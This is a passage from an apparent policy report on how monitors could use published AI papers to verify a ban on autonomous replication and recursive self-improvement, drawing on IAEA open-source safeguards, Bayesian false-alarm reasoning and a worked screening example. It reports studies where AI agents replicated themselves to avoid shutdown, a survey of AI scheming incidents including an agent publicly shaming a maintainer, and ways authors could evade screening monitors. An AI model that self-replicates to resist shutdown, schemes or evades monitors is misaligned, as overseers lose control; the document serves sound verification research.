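### Capability, skill, intent and breach

A monitor could use a paper to support any of four claims: that a capability exists, that a group has the skill to develop it further, that the group intends to, or that someone has broken a rule. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the next.

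Papers are best at showing that a capability exists, especially if they include enough material for others to repeat the work. They are much weaker evidence that a capability is absent. GPT-5 failed in all 47 of its runs in Air and colleagues' study, but a different prompt might have succeeded, and Scher notes that nobody can currently put a reliable upper bound on what an AI system can do. If company documents don't mention a capability, that is even weaker evidence of its absence. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from one set of capability thresholds in its safety policy, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

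To show that a group has the skill to go further, a monitor needs to know what the next step requires and whether the group can do it. Testing a training method on eight chips does not show that a group can train a leading model, which also takes thousands of chips, a lot of data and a large engineering team. Author lists do not help much either. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 names 1,135 contributors, while the head of an Amazon AI laboratory estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

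Renda and colleagues distinguish between a state that already has the facilities for a nuclear process, one that could build them, and one that could acquire the ability to build them. Evidence can prove that a state has the facilities, but the other two cases always require judgement. Renda and colleagues cite research suggesting that American intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programmes have been wrong by about five years. AI capabilities change so quickly that an error of one year could make an assessment useless.

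Intent is harder to establish because papers describe work already done. Authors often end with ambitious plans that they never carry out, and the same experiment can serve either to build a dangerous system or to warn others about it. The draft agreement would partly avoid this problem by presuming that developers who train a model beyond the agreement's limits without authorisation are trying to create superintelligence. A monitor would then have to prove only the training run. This presumption might be harsh on a careless laboratory, but it suits a rule meant to prevent accidents as well as deliberate projects.

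To show a breach, a monitor has to establish who did the work, where and when they did it, which rules applied and whether they had permission. A paper's authors may not be the people responsible. Palisade's researchers tested models that others had developed, so if developing systems that can replicate were banned, their paper would be evidence against those developers.

Published documents can give inspectors reason to investigate, as a nuclear case from 2004 shows. *IAEA*, a 2005 news report in Arms Control Today, describes how the agency began investigating Egypt after reading open documents by current and former officials of the country's atomic energy authority. The documents pointed to undeclared nuclear activities. The IAEA questioned Egyptian officials in September 2004 and then sent inspectors. It found that Egypt had failed to report nuclear material, facilities and experiments,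 some of them related to producing plutonium. The undeclared material included 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride.

The IAEA had therefore established a breach, but it found no sign of a weapons programme, and Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its obligations. Further undeclared material turned up later. In *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (2009), Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, criticised the agency for reporting these findings slowly and incompletely, but he saw no grounds to conclude that Egypt had deliberately evaded its obligations.

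The Egyptian publications were useful largely because the IAEA could compare them with Egypt's declarations. The agency's analysts routinely compare papers and patents with declarations, according to IAEA staff El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues (2014) in *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities*. AI developers make no equivalent declarations, but Scher suggests that high-risk organisations could register their research plans with the verification authorities in advance. If a paper then described prohibited work, either the authorities had wrongly approved the plan or the researchers had evaded registration, and a monitor with access to the register could find out which.

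### Bayes' rule and false alarms

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If one paper in 10,000 reports prohibited work, the odds that a paper picked at random does so are 1 to 9,999. In odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

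The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the paper is a violation, divided by the probability of seeing it if the paper is lawful. A sign that appears in 30 percent of violations and 20 percent of lawful papers has a ratio of 1.5, so it raises the odds of a violation only slightly. A change of topic might be such a sign. A sign that never appeared in lawful papers would have an infinite ratio and prove a violation, but in practice the ratio is always finite, because authors make mistakes and readers misunderstand papers.

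Suppose a monitor screens 20,000 papers a year and two of them are violations. Suppose also that the screen flags 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful papers. All four numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured how well such a screen would work.

On average, the screen would flag 1.8 of the two violations and about 200 lawful papers, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged papers would be violations. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 90 percent divided by 1 percent, or 90, which raises the odds that a paper is a violation from 1:9,999 to about 1:111.

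A screen that is right about 99 percent of lawful papers and 90 percent of violations is still wrong about most of its flags, because the base rate (the share of all papers that are violations) is so low. There are so many lawful papers that the 1 percent flagged by mistake far outnumber the violations.

If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 percent, the screen would flag about 20 lawful papers, and roughly 8 percent of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one lawful paper in 11,000. Expert human reviewers would struggle to be that consistent, given how vaguely the draft agreement defines restricted research.

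Narrowing the search helps as much as improving the screen. If the monitor could limit the search to 2,000 papers on training methods without excluding either violation, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would again produce about 20 false flags, and 8 percent of all flags would be correct.

A successful ban would make the problem worse. Scher's informal and admittedly speculative estimate is that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. Suppose this reduced the prohibited papers in the example from two a year to one every five years. With the original screen, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would then be correct. Officials might start ignoring the flags after a long run of false alarms, even though such a run would not show that the monitoring was badly designed.

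### Combining independent signs

Monitors can do much better by combining signs, since Bayes' rule lets them multiply the likelihood ratios. A flag from the original screen leaves the odds of a violation at 1 to 111. Suppose a reviewer then checks the code for evidence that the method was tested on a general-purpose model, and finds it in 80 percent of violations but only 4 percent of lawful papers. The likelihood ratio is 20, so a flagged paper with this evidence has odds of about 20 to 111, or a 15 percent chance of being a violation.

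The reviewer might next check whether the project is missing from an official register, which could be true of half the violations and 2.5 percent of the lawful papers. This ratio is also 20, and a paper with all three signs has a 78 percent chance of being a violation. These numbers are invented too, but they show how three imperfect signs can together make a strong case.

But a monitor that required all three signs would miss most prohibited papers, because only 36 percent of violations would have all three. It is better to let a missing sign lower the odds without clearing the paper. A flagged paper with the code evidence but a registered project would still have about an 8 percent chance of being a violation, which might justify a polite question to the authors.

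Multiplying the ratios works only if the signs are independent, both among violations and among lawful papers, so that having one sign makes a paper no more likely to have another. Two uses of "self-improving" in the same abstract should count as one sign. A start-up trying to impress investors may boast of automating AI research in a preprint, a press release and several job advertisements, and these are hardly separate evidence. Monitors who multiplied the ratios for such related signs could become almost certain of something false.

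Evidence from different kinds of sources is more likely to be independent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that public information about hidden data centres is most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. A paper might likewise lead inspectors to a laboratory, where they could examine computer records that the paper's authors had no role in publicising.

### Inferring aims from publication records

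Researchers in the nuclear field have tried to infer people's aims from the whole sequence of their publications. The most ambitious attempt comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2023) asked whether a computer could predict that scientists would later publish on a nuclear technology. They borrowed the idea from research on predicting drivers' destinations from the first part of a trip.

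Their test case was OPAL, a 20-megawatt research reactor in Australia that produces medical isotopes and neutron beams for research. They tried to predict a 2008 paper on the reactor's cryogenic engineering from the earlier work of five of the paper's nine authors, the ones with a publication history in the Scopus database. They collected 29,196 Scopus records, 278 of them papers by these five and the rest by their co-authors.

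The team first used software to sort the words in the five authors' titles and abstracts into ten topics. They scored every paper on each topic and used the scores to place it in a cell of a ten-dimensional grid, so papers in the same cell covered similar mixtures of topics. The records filled 603 cells. The team then traced each author's career as a path from one cell to the next and recorded the number of years between papers, which gave 403 paths.

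They then applied inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what rewards would explain observed behaviour. The team chose four possible destinations, the OPAL paper's cell and three others, and trained the method on 14 to 18 other authors' paths to each. They used Bayes' rule to estimate which destination each of the five authors was heading for, updating the estimate as they revealed more of the author's path.

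Each path was 14 steps long. After two steps, the method had picked the right destination for three of the five authors. After 11 steps, it was right about four. For the remaining author, another destination looked more likely than the right one for most of the path, and the two were practically tied at the thirteenth step.

These results are interesting but very weak evidence. Someone guessing at random among the four destinations would get at least three out of five right about one time in ten. The team also defined the topics using the five authors' own papers, which a monitor looking for unknown violators could not do. The aim was early detection, but the reactor had started up in August 2006, before the paper that the method was meant to predict.

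The study also gives no false-alarm rate, the number a monitor would need most. All five test authors had gone on to write the OPAL paper, so the results do not show how often the method would wrongly predict it for someone else. Without that rate, nobody can calculate what share of the method's predictions would be right in a large population of researchers. A journal version, *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (2024), presents the work as a proof of concept on a civil technology and suggests using the method to decide which activities deserve further investigation.

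Other nuclear research has the more modest goal of using publications to map expertise. *Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment* (Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) analyses 33,517 nuclear papers from 2000 to 2019. It models how influence spreads through networks of collaborators to identify the most influential authors on different topics over time. El Gebaly and colleagues ran case studies at the IAEA that linked papers and patents to map collaboration within and between countries. Patents can give an early warning, since inventors often file them before publishing anything else.

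Before mapping a field, analysts have to decide which papers belong to it. *NukeLM* (Burke et al., 2021) describes a language model that sorts research articles by their relevance to nuclear topics. The model performed better when it received extra training on text from the field before learning to sort the articles.

Maps of this kind could help monitors find groups with relevant skills, including small, little-noticed groups that had worked with leading laboratories. They would be poor evidence of intent, because under a ban the best-connected authors would include many safety and verification researchers, whose papers would cite the same methods and often share co-authors with the methods' inventors.

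## How papers and releases could be screened

Nobody could read every new AI paper closely, so a monitor needs a way to decide which ones a person should open. arXiv, the preprint server that AI researchers use most, received 40,363 submissions across all subjects in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that this was a record and almost twice the figure for September 2024. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* shows 136,823 new computer science articles that year, or about 375 a day. Its listing for the artificial intelligence category alone, *Authors and titles for July 2026*, has 4,580 entries, and many papers that a monitor would want are in neighbouring categories such as machine learning.

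AI tools have contributed to the growth by making papers quicker to produce. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, but Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the site still received 42,000 that month. The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so co-authors can take turns. Some work is also moving to sites that a monitor watching only arXiv would miss. One of them, Hexagon, collects AI-written "pre-preprints" that nobody has fully checked, according to RMF24's Polish news report *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*.

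If a screen wrongly flagged 1 percent of last year's computer science articles, reviewers would face nearly 1,400 false alarms, about 26 a week. Violations would be so rare that most weeks would probably have none.

### How the IAEA does it

The IAEA has faced a smaller version of this problem since the mid-1990s, when it began saving public information about nuclear activities in an internal database, the Open Source Information System (OSIS). At first, staff searched the internet by hand, printed what they found to PDF and ran scripts to upload the files. In early 2018 the agency launched a new version that automated much of the collecting and formatting. Skoeld, Courbon and Spence (2018), in *OSIS 2.0*, write that analysts had to stay in charge of judging relevance, choosing categories and deciding who should receive an item. They also ask how far automation could go before it made the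 results less reliable.

In the current system, as Krawec describes it, OSIS searches the web for a list of keywords about the nuclear fuel cycle and related materials and technologies. Twice a day it adds new items, including news reports, government publications, company announcements, blog posts, journal articles, photographs and videos. Software tags each item with the country, facility, publisher or author, and stage of the fuel cycle, and an AI model estimates how relevant the item is to safeguards.

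Analysts then confirm or discard each item and correct wrong tags. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day on the database. The agency uses the confirmed items in its yearly review of each country's nuclear programme.

Keyword search is the weakest part of this process, since it finds only documents that contain the chosen words. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes IAEA prototypes that ranked new documents by predicted relevance and sorted them by the part of the fuel cycle they concerned. The agency was also interested in measuring how similar documents are, which could help it spot new lines of research and match work by collaborators in different countries. In *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges*, Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024) report that such tools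 have improved the agency's collection and review, though they work for the IAEA and are assessing their own agency.

A confirmed item still has to be compared with what the country has declared and what inspectors have seen. Iancu, Wilson and Erlendsson, also of the IAEA, describe a platform that organises more than a billion records, including publications and patents, into a picture of a country's nuclear activity, which analysts can check for inconsistencies with its declarations. The agency also checks tips from outsiders before relying on them. Parada and colleagues say the checks range from safeguards data to "google searches and common sense".

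AI has a limited role in screening. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a summary of expert discussions, concludes that AI already helps to find and prioritise open-source information but cannot replace analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions.

### Krawec's version for AI

Krawec's "OSIS for AI" would hold conference proceedings, records of research collaborations, social media posts, leaked information and shipping data on computing hardware, as well as the papers, model announcements, company disclosures and patents described earlier.

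Krawec judged each IAEA tool on four criteria: how complex it would be to build, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to build it, and how soon it could exist. Krawec rated the database highest, partly because a funded research group could start it soon, and rated voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible because it depends on their goodwill. Mandatory hardware inventories received a low rating because they would need a central authority with the power to demand them.

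These ratings cover only how easy a tool would be to build, and Krawec did not test whether the database would reveal a breach. In OSIS, analysts can see why an item matters from its tag for the stage of the fuel cycle. None of Krawec's proposed tags serves this purpose, so the AI version would need a tag for the type of restricted research, and someone would have to define the types. A public database would let outsiders correct mistakes, but it would also let rule-breakers see what the monitor had found.

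### One preprint from collection to decision

Suppose that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is in force and a new preprint appears. This example is invented. Researchers from a university in Dublin and a start-up in Singapore let an AI agent control the training of a small language model. Every night for 50 nights, the agent altered the training recipe, trained for eight hours on eight H100 chips, and kept any change that raised the test score. The researchers report that the final recipe needs 30 percent less computing to reach the same score, and they have released their code.

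The morning search collects the preprint because its abstract contains "agent" and "training recipe". A keyword search might have missed it if the abstract had instead contained "closed-loop hyperparameter search", which could describe the same experiment. The monitor therefore also collects abstracts that closely resemble older papers on restricted topics, even if the wording differs. It saves dated copies of the paper and the code, since authors can revise a preprint or delete a repository.

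By Thursday the same work has also appeared in a code repository, a company blog post, a workshop paper and a news story. The software merges all five into one record, so that a single experiment does not look like five pieces of evidence. But merging can hide a repeat of the experiment on a much larger model, because the new abstract may read almost exactly like the old one. The record should therefore be reopened whenever a version reports a different model or more computing. The Russian news site The Insider reports that arXiv's moderators increasingly see work that authors have artificially split into several papers, so the monitor would sometimes have to piece one experiment together from several records.

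The software then tags the record, and a reviewer later corrects it:

| Field | Software's tag | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Ireland | Ireland and Singapore |
| Organisation | University | University and start-up |
| Model | Claude | The team's own small language model |
| Hardware | Eight H100s | Eight H100s |
| Computing used | 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
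| Type of research | Training methods | Training methods, AI R&D automation |

The software chose the wrong model because the agent that ran the experiments used Claude. It also counted the computing for only one night.

The software then gives the preprint 6 points out of 9, which ranks it twelfth among the 90 papers collected that morning. The preprint gains points because it describes a new method for a general-purpose model, and loses some because the experiment is small. The score sets the order in which people read the papers and is not the probability of a breach. If reviewers read the top 20 papers every day, they will reach this one on a normal day but perhaps not on the day a large conference posts its proceedings. Reading every paper above a fixed score would avoid that problem, though the queue would sometimes grow long.

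The reviewer, who knows how developers train language models, first checks whether the model is general-purpose. It is, since the team trained it on ordinary web text. The reviewer then considers whether the saving is large enough to matter. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a 30 percent saving is worth about four months of progress. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that is "dramatic", and the team tested the recipe on only one small model.

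The reviewer then asks whether the agent started a new model each night or continued training the same one. The paper mentions "fifty nightly runs". If these were separate runs, each would be far below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the threshold above which the draft agreement allows only whitelisted techniques. But the code loads the previous night's model every evening, so the team arguably carried out one run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP with a technique not on the whitelist. The repository's history dates the work to two months after the rule took effect.

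The reviewer now compares the paper with other sources. The official register of research plans lists a project at the university as "small-scale tuning experiments" and mentions neither the agent nor the total computing. The start-up is not on the register, and it is advertising for an engineer to "scale automated training". The advertisement adds little, because many AI companies are hiring for similar work. The register entry matters more, because the agent and the total computing are what make the project questionable.

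The reviewer flags the preprint and writes down a question for the authors about whether they counted the 50 nights as one run, since an honest team could easily have counted them as 50. A second reviewer reads the paper without seeing the first one's opinion. The record includes the saved copies, the original and corrected tags, the rule as it stood at the time, and both reviewers' reasons. The monitor would have to restrict access to this record, because a leaked flag could harm researchers who had done nothing wrong. The monitor also needs a short reason for every paper it discards, so that it can later check whether reviewers treated some countries or institutions more harshly than others.

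Finding out what such a system misses is much harder. Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen papers that the software had ranked too low for review, and found no violations. They could be 95 percent confident only that violations made up less than about 1 percent of the low-ranked papers. If there were 100,000 low-ranked papers a year, they could still include up to about 1,000 violations.

A more useful test would run the software on papers published before the ban. Monitors know which older training methods proved important, so they could check whether the software would have ranked the papers that introduced them highly when they first appeared. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer would be a hard case. It mainly reported results on machine translation, so a hurried reader could have taken it for research on a specific application, which the draft agreement exempts.

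### Monitors that already use public data

The research organisation Epoch AI already runs parts of what Krawec proposes. Its *Leading AI companies* combines a database of companies' revenue, funding, staff and computing power, estimates of how many chips the main developers use, and a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI updated the company database and the job archive in late November 2026. In October it also estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month, which is close to what a monitor of AI R&D automation would want to know.

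Job postings can reveal a lot about a lab's plans. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the positions open at several leading labs in early March. OpenAI had 15 openings for an unreleased consumer device, from which they inferred that the device was portable and had a camera and its own AI chip. Some postings were closer to the subject of a ban. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds realistic, long-running environments for training agents, and OpenAI wanted researchers to develop reinforcement learning methods in which models learn through self-play, simulators and synthetic feedback.

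Denain and Hutcheson warn that a job posting describes a role a company wants to fill, and that one posting may lead to ten hires or none. They found postings most informative about new projects, because a posting for an existing product rarely shows whether the company is extending it or building something new. Companies also differ in what they advertise. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, listed 27 jobs for people who produce or label training data. Other labs also rely on this work but tend to outsource it or hire less visibly, so a lack of postings is poor evidence that the work isn't happening.

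The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has built something closer to a full screening system, although it screens social media posts. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for signs of scheming by AI systems in everyday use, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their users or developers did not intend. The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI along with a term that suggested scheming or expressed shock, and kept only those with an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, because these might include a transcript. This produced 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

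A cheap language model read all the posts first, with instructions to keep any borderline case. It removed about 95 percent of them and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest out of 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error when the evidence was unclear. 895 posts scored 5 or more. The researchers merged reports of the same incident, first by matching similar wording and then by matching the product and type of action within 60 days. They also checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They ended up with 698 incidents, about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

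Most of the incidents were fairly minor, with 516 scoring 5, one scoring 8, and none scoring 9. In the one that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming the maintainer.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. This suggests that extra talk about AI doesn't fully explain the rise, though more people using agents could explain part of it.

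To check the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 selected posts on the same scale as the model. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and the experts' combined score. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the average of two experts' scores is steadier than either expert's alone. The researchers tested nine models three times each, and each model gave similar scores every time. The expert check did not cover the first filter, so the number of real incidents that filter discarded is unknown. The researchers also accept that some screenshots may be fake.

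A monitor of research papers could copy much of this design. A cheap model could discard the obviously irrelevant papers and a stronger one could score the rest, while experts rated a sample to check both. But papers would be harder to search than the posts. A user who posts a screenshot has usually noticed that something went wrong, and a search can find words like "lied". Researchers who broke the rules would avoid drawing attention to the breach, and the crucial detail might be in an appendix or the code. Missing a paper could also do more harm than missing a post, because the posts were used to follow a trend, while the missed paper could be the only violation that year. Shaffer Shane and colleagues could protect people's privacy by removing usernames, but a monitor checking compliance would need the researchers' names.

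Bollinger and colleagues drew on 14 expert interviews to rate 12 public or partly public signs that an AI system had escaped human control. Transcripts that users post scored high for feasibility and value. Activity in public code repositories scored high for feasibility and medium for value. Round-the-clock activity scored low for value because it is easy to imitate. None of the 12 signs is a research paper. Bollinger and colleagues concluded that open-source methods can reveal anomalies but cannot reliably detect a loss of control on their own.

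### Language models as first readers

Only software could skim several hundred papers a day. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told RMF24 that going through all the new papers every day had become impossible without AI tools to pick out the most valuable ones. A monitor would need similar tools, but to pick out papers that may show prohibited autonomous capabilities.

There appears to be no published test of how well models sort AI papers by the categories of a proposed ban, so the closest evidence comes from related tasks. In the study of posts on X, a good model agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, when it had a detailed scale and each post contained the evidence needed to judge it. Judging research seems harder.

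*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, recognised every proposal that experts had judged sound but only 5 percent of those they had judged unsound. With a harsher prompt, it caught 56 percent of the unsound proposals but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Newer models are much stronger, so these numbers are out of date, but changing the wording of a monitor's instructions could still greatly change the number of flags for the same papers. Monitors would have to repeat their accuracy tests after every change of model or prompt.

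*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers rated each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters felt strongly confident. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

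The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with them 77 percent of the time. The test used only 92 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and even the best is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

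There are reasons to treat the result with caution. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that the researchers or the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models also did better when the two proposals answered different questions. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on 74 such pairs. Baig and colleagues think models may give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its prompt, and they expect future models to close the gap.

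The task in TASTE also differs from screening. The models had to predict which of two ideas experts would prefer, and even the experts often disagreed before they had talked. A screener mostly has to check a paper against a written rule, such as by finding how many chips the team used, whether it trained a general-purpose model, or whether it released the code. A person can check the answers to these questions, so the low scores on TASTE do not show that a model would get them wrong.

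However, some parts of the draft agreement require the kind of judgement that TASTE measures. To decide whether a new method would "materially advance" progress toward superintelligence, a reader has to predict how important the idea will become. TASTE suggests that current models should not make that decision.

It would make sense for models to answer the factual questions and quote the passage behind each answer, so that a reviewer could check it in seconds. People would then judge how important the method was. The IAEA's experts, who met in January 2025, recommended a similar approach, in which a language model retrieves and cites source documents. They also suggested trying smaller, more transparent models for sorting text. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a monitor may still have to explain to a government why it flagged a paper, which is easier with a simple model.

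Authors could also learn to mislead the screening software. A team that wanted to avoid attention could describe a general-purpose model as a tool for one industry, or leave the amount of computing out of the paper. Somebody might post a fake preprint in a rival laboratory's name to get that laboratory investigated. Parada and colleagues quote an IAEA warning that generative AI could be used to plant false information in open sources. A person should therefore confirm that the named authors wrote a paper before a monitor acts on it.

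## Telling benign research from prohibited research

After confirming that a flagged paper is genuine, a reviewer then decides whether the work is prohibited or only resembles prohibited work. This is hard because most research on AI agents is dual-use, meaning its results serve permitted purposes as well as harmful or prohibited ones.

Governments usually deal with dual-use technology by listing the sensitive items. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes the checks that academics may face when they work with colleagues in rival countries. They might look up partners on sanctions lists, ask whether a partner has military links, and consult the US Commerce Control List, which names export-controlled items such as encryption software. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these tools account for the distinctive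 features of a particular technology.

A list of dangerous skills is of little use in monitoring AI autonomy research, because the skills that make an agent useful are largely the ones that make it dangerous. Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a system that writes better code might also write code to replicate itself. An agent that can install a customer's software on a rented server, and repair it when it crashes, already has much of what it would need to keep a copy of itself running there.

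The same is true of AI R&D automation. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, divide the skills it requires into software engineering and research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. Software companies already pay for agents that are good engineers, and any scientist would like an assistant with good research taste. A ban on research that improves either skill would cover most work on AI agents.

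Safety research has this problem too. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "capability externalities" for performance gains that accompany safety gains. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. This improves both the model's behavior and its performance on tasks.

### The published work to be sorted

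Four groups of published work show these difficulties in practice. The first is tests of autonomous replication, which researchers have run since at least 2024, mostly as warnings. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) built agents on two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They found that both could replicate themselves and use this ability to avoid shutdown and create a chain of copies. They called their findings a "timely alert" and asked for international governance of self-replication.

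A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), extended the tests to thirty models from eight families so the researchers could see how the ability changed with model size and version. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests of separate skills come from a benchmark called RepliBench. *SOCK* grades models on two scales, one for making a working copy and one for how well the copies persist. Air and colleagues' 2026 experiment added the step of breaking into another computer. All these researchers tested existing models.

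Some researchers build agents that change themselves. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding tasks instead. It starts with one simple agent. In each round, an agent from a growing archive studies its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

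After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and ways to handle long texts. The underlying language model and the procedure that chose which agents to modify stayed fixed. The team ran the experiments in sandboxes, under human oversight, and published the code.

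According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can modify itself and also edit the procedure it uses to do so. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

Researchers working on training efficiency try to produce equally good models with less computing. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an automated loop that ran about 700 experiments on nanochat, a small language model project, and found about 20 changes that transferred. These changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The post also covers AlphaEvolve, a Google system that alters programs, scores them automatically and keeps the best. AlphaEvolve made a piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster. Related work on distributed training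 reduces the data that computers in different places must exchange to train one model together.

The newest group is AI agents that do alignment research, which is meant to make models behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents saw the scores but not the test questions.

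For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents did not know about. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven of the failures that the people covered. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results, which suggests that they needed little guidance on this kind of problem.

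### The authors' stated purpose

A monitor could sort papers by their authors' stated aims. This would correctly classify the paper by Pan and colleagues as benign. They said they were raising an alarm, and their conduct was consistent with that, since they tested two publicly available models and made neither more capable. A monitor who looked only at the title, which states that AI has crossed a red line, might have taken the paper as an admission of prohibited research.

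Judging research by its purpose works badly for *ReSI* (2026), whose full title includes "recursive safety improvement". The project uses automated experiments to develop safety training suited to a particular model and its weaknesses, so a monitor who went by purpose would pass it without further questions. But a ban on recursive self-improvement would be meant to cover automated loops that keep improving a model, and someone would have to check whether people still approve the steps in this one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have passed just as easily, despite its effect on capabilities.

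A paper's stated purpose can also make benign research look prohibited. Zhang and colleagues write hopefully about "self-accelerating" progress, which would alarm a monitor, but they improved the software around a frozen model, which the draft agreement might not restrict at all.

Anyone can state a safety purpose. If safety work were exempt, many authors would start describing their work as safety research, and some of them would be sincere. A stated purpose is more useful as a clue to what may come next. Zhang and colleagues say they envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, and that they left this for later work. A monitor should look out for that work.

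### The capability shown

Judging research by its results avoids the problem of insincere authors. This works well for the A-Evolve-Training project, which Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. An AI system ran all of a mid-sized model's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. For several weeks, without human involvement, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth of about 4,000.

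The project's authors claimed only that it was the first publicly reported autonomous run of its size. A monitor who looked at the demonstrated capability would still be right to put the paper near the top of the list for review.

The same monitor would also flag Pan and colleagues' paper, which demonstrates one of the most feared capabilities. As with Air and colleagues' experiment, any questions would be for the models' developers. Flagging the paper would mainly discourage researchers from running such tests.

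The size of a demonstrated gain can be a misleading measure of capability. The Darwin Gödel Machine multiplied its SWE-bench score by 2.5, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a minimal agent so that any improvement would be easy to see. A small gain can also come from a research loop capable of much more. The nanochat experiments made it 11 percent quicker to match a seven-year-old model, a gain too small for any sensible threshold to catch. The company Prime Intellect then ran the same loop for 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline.

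### The generality of the method

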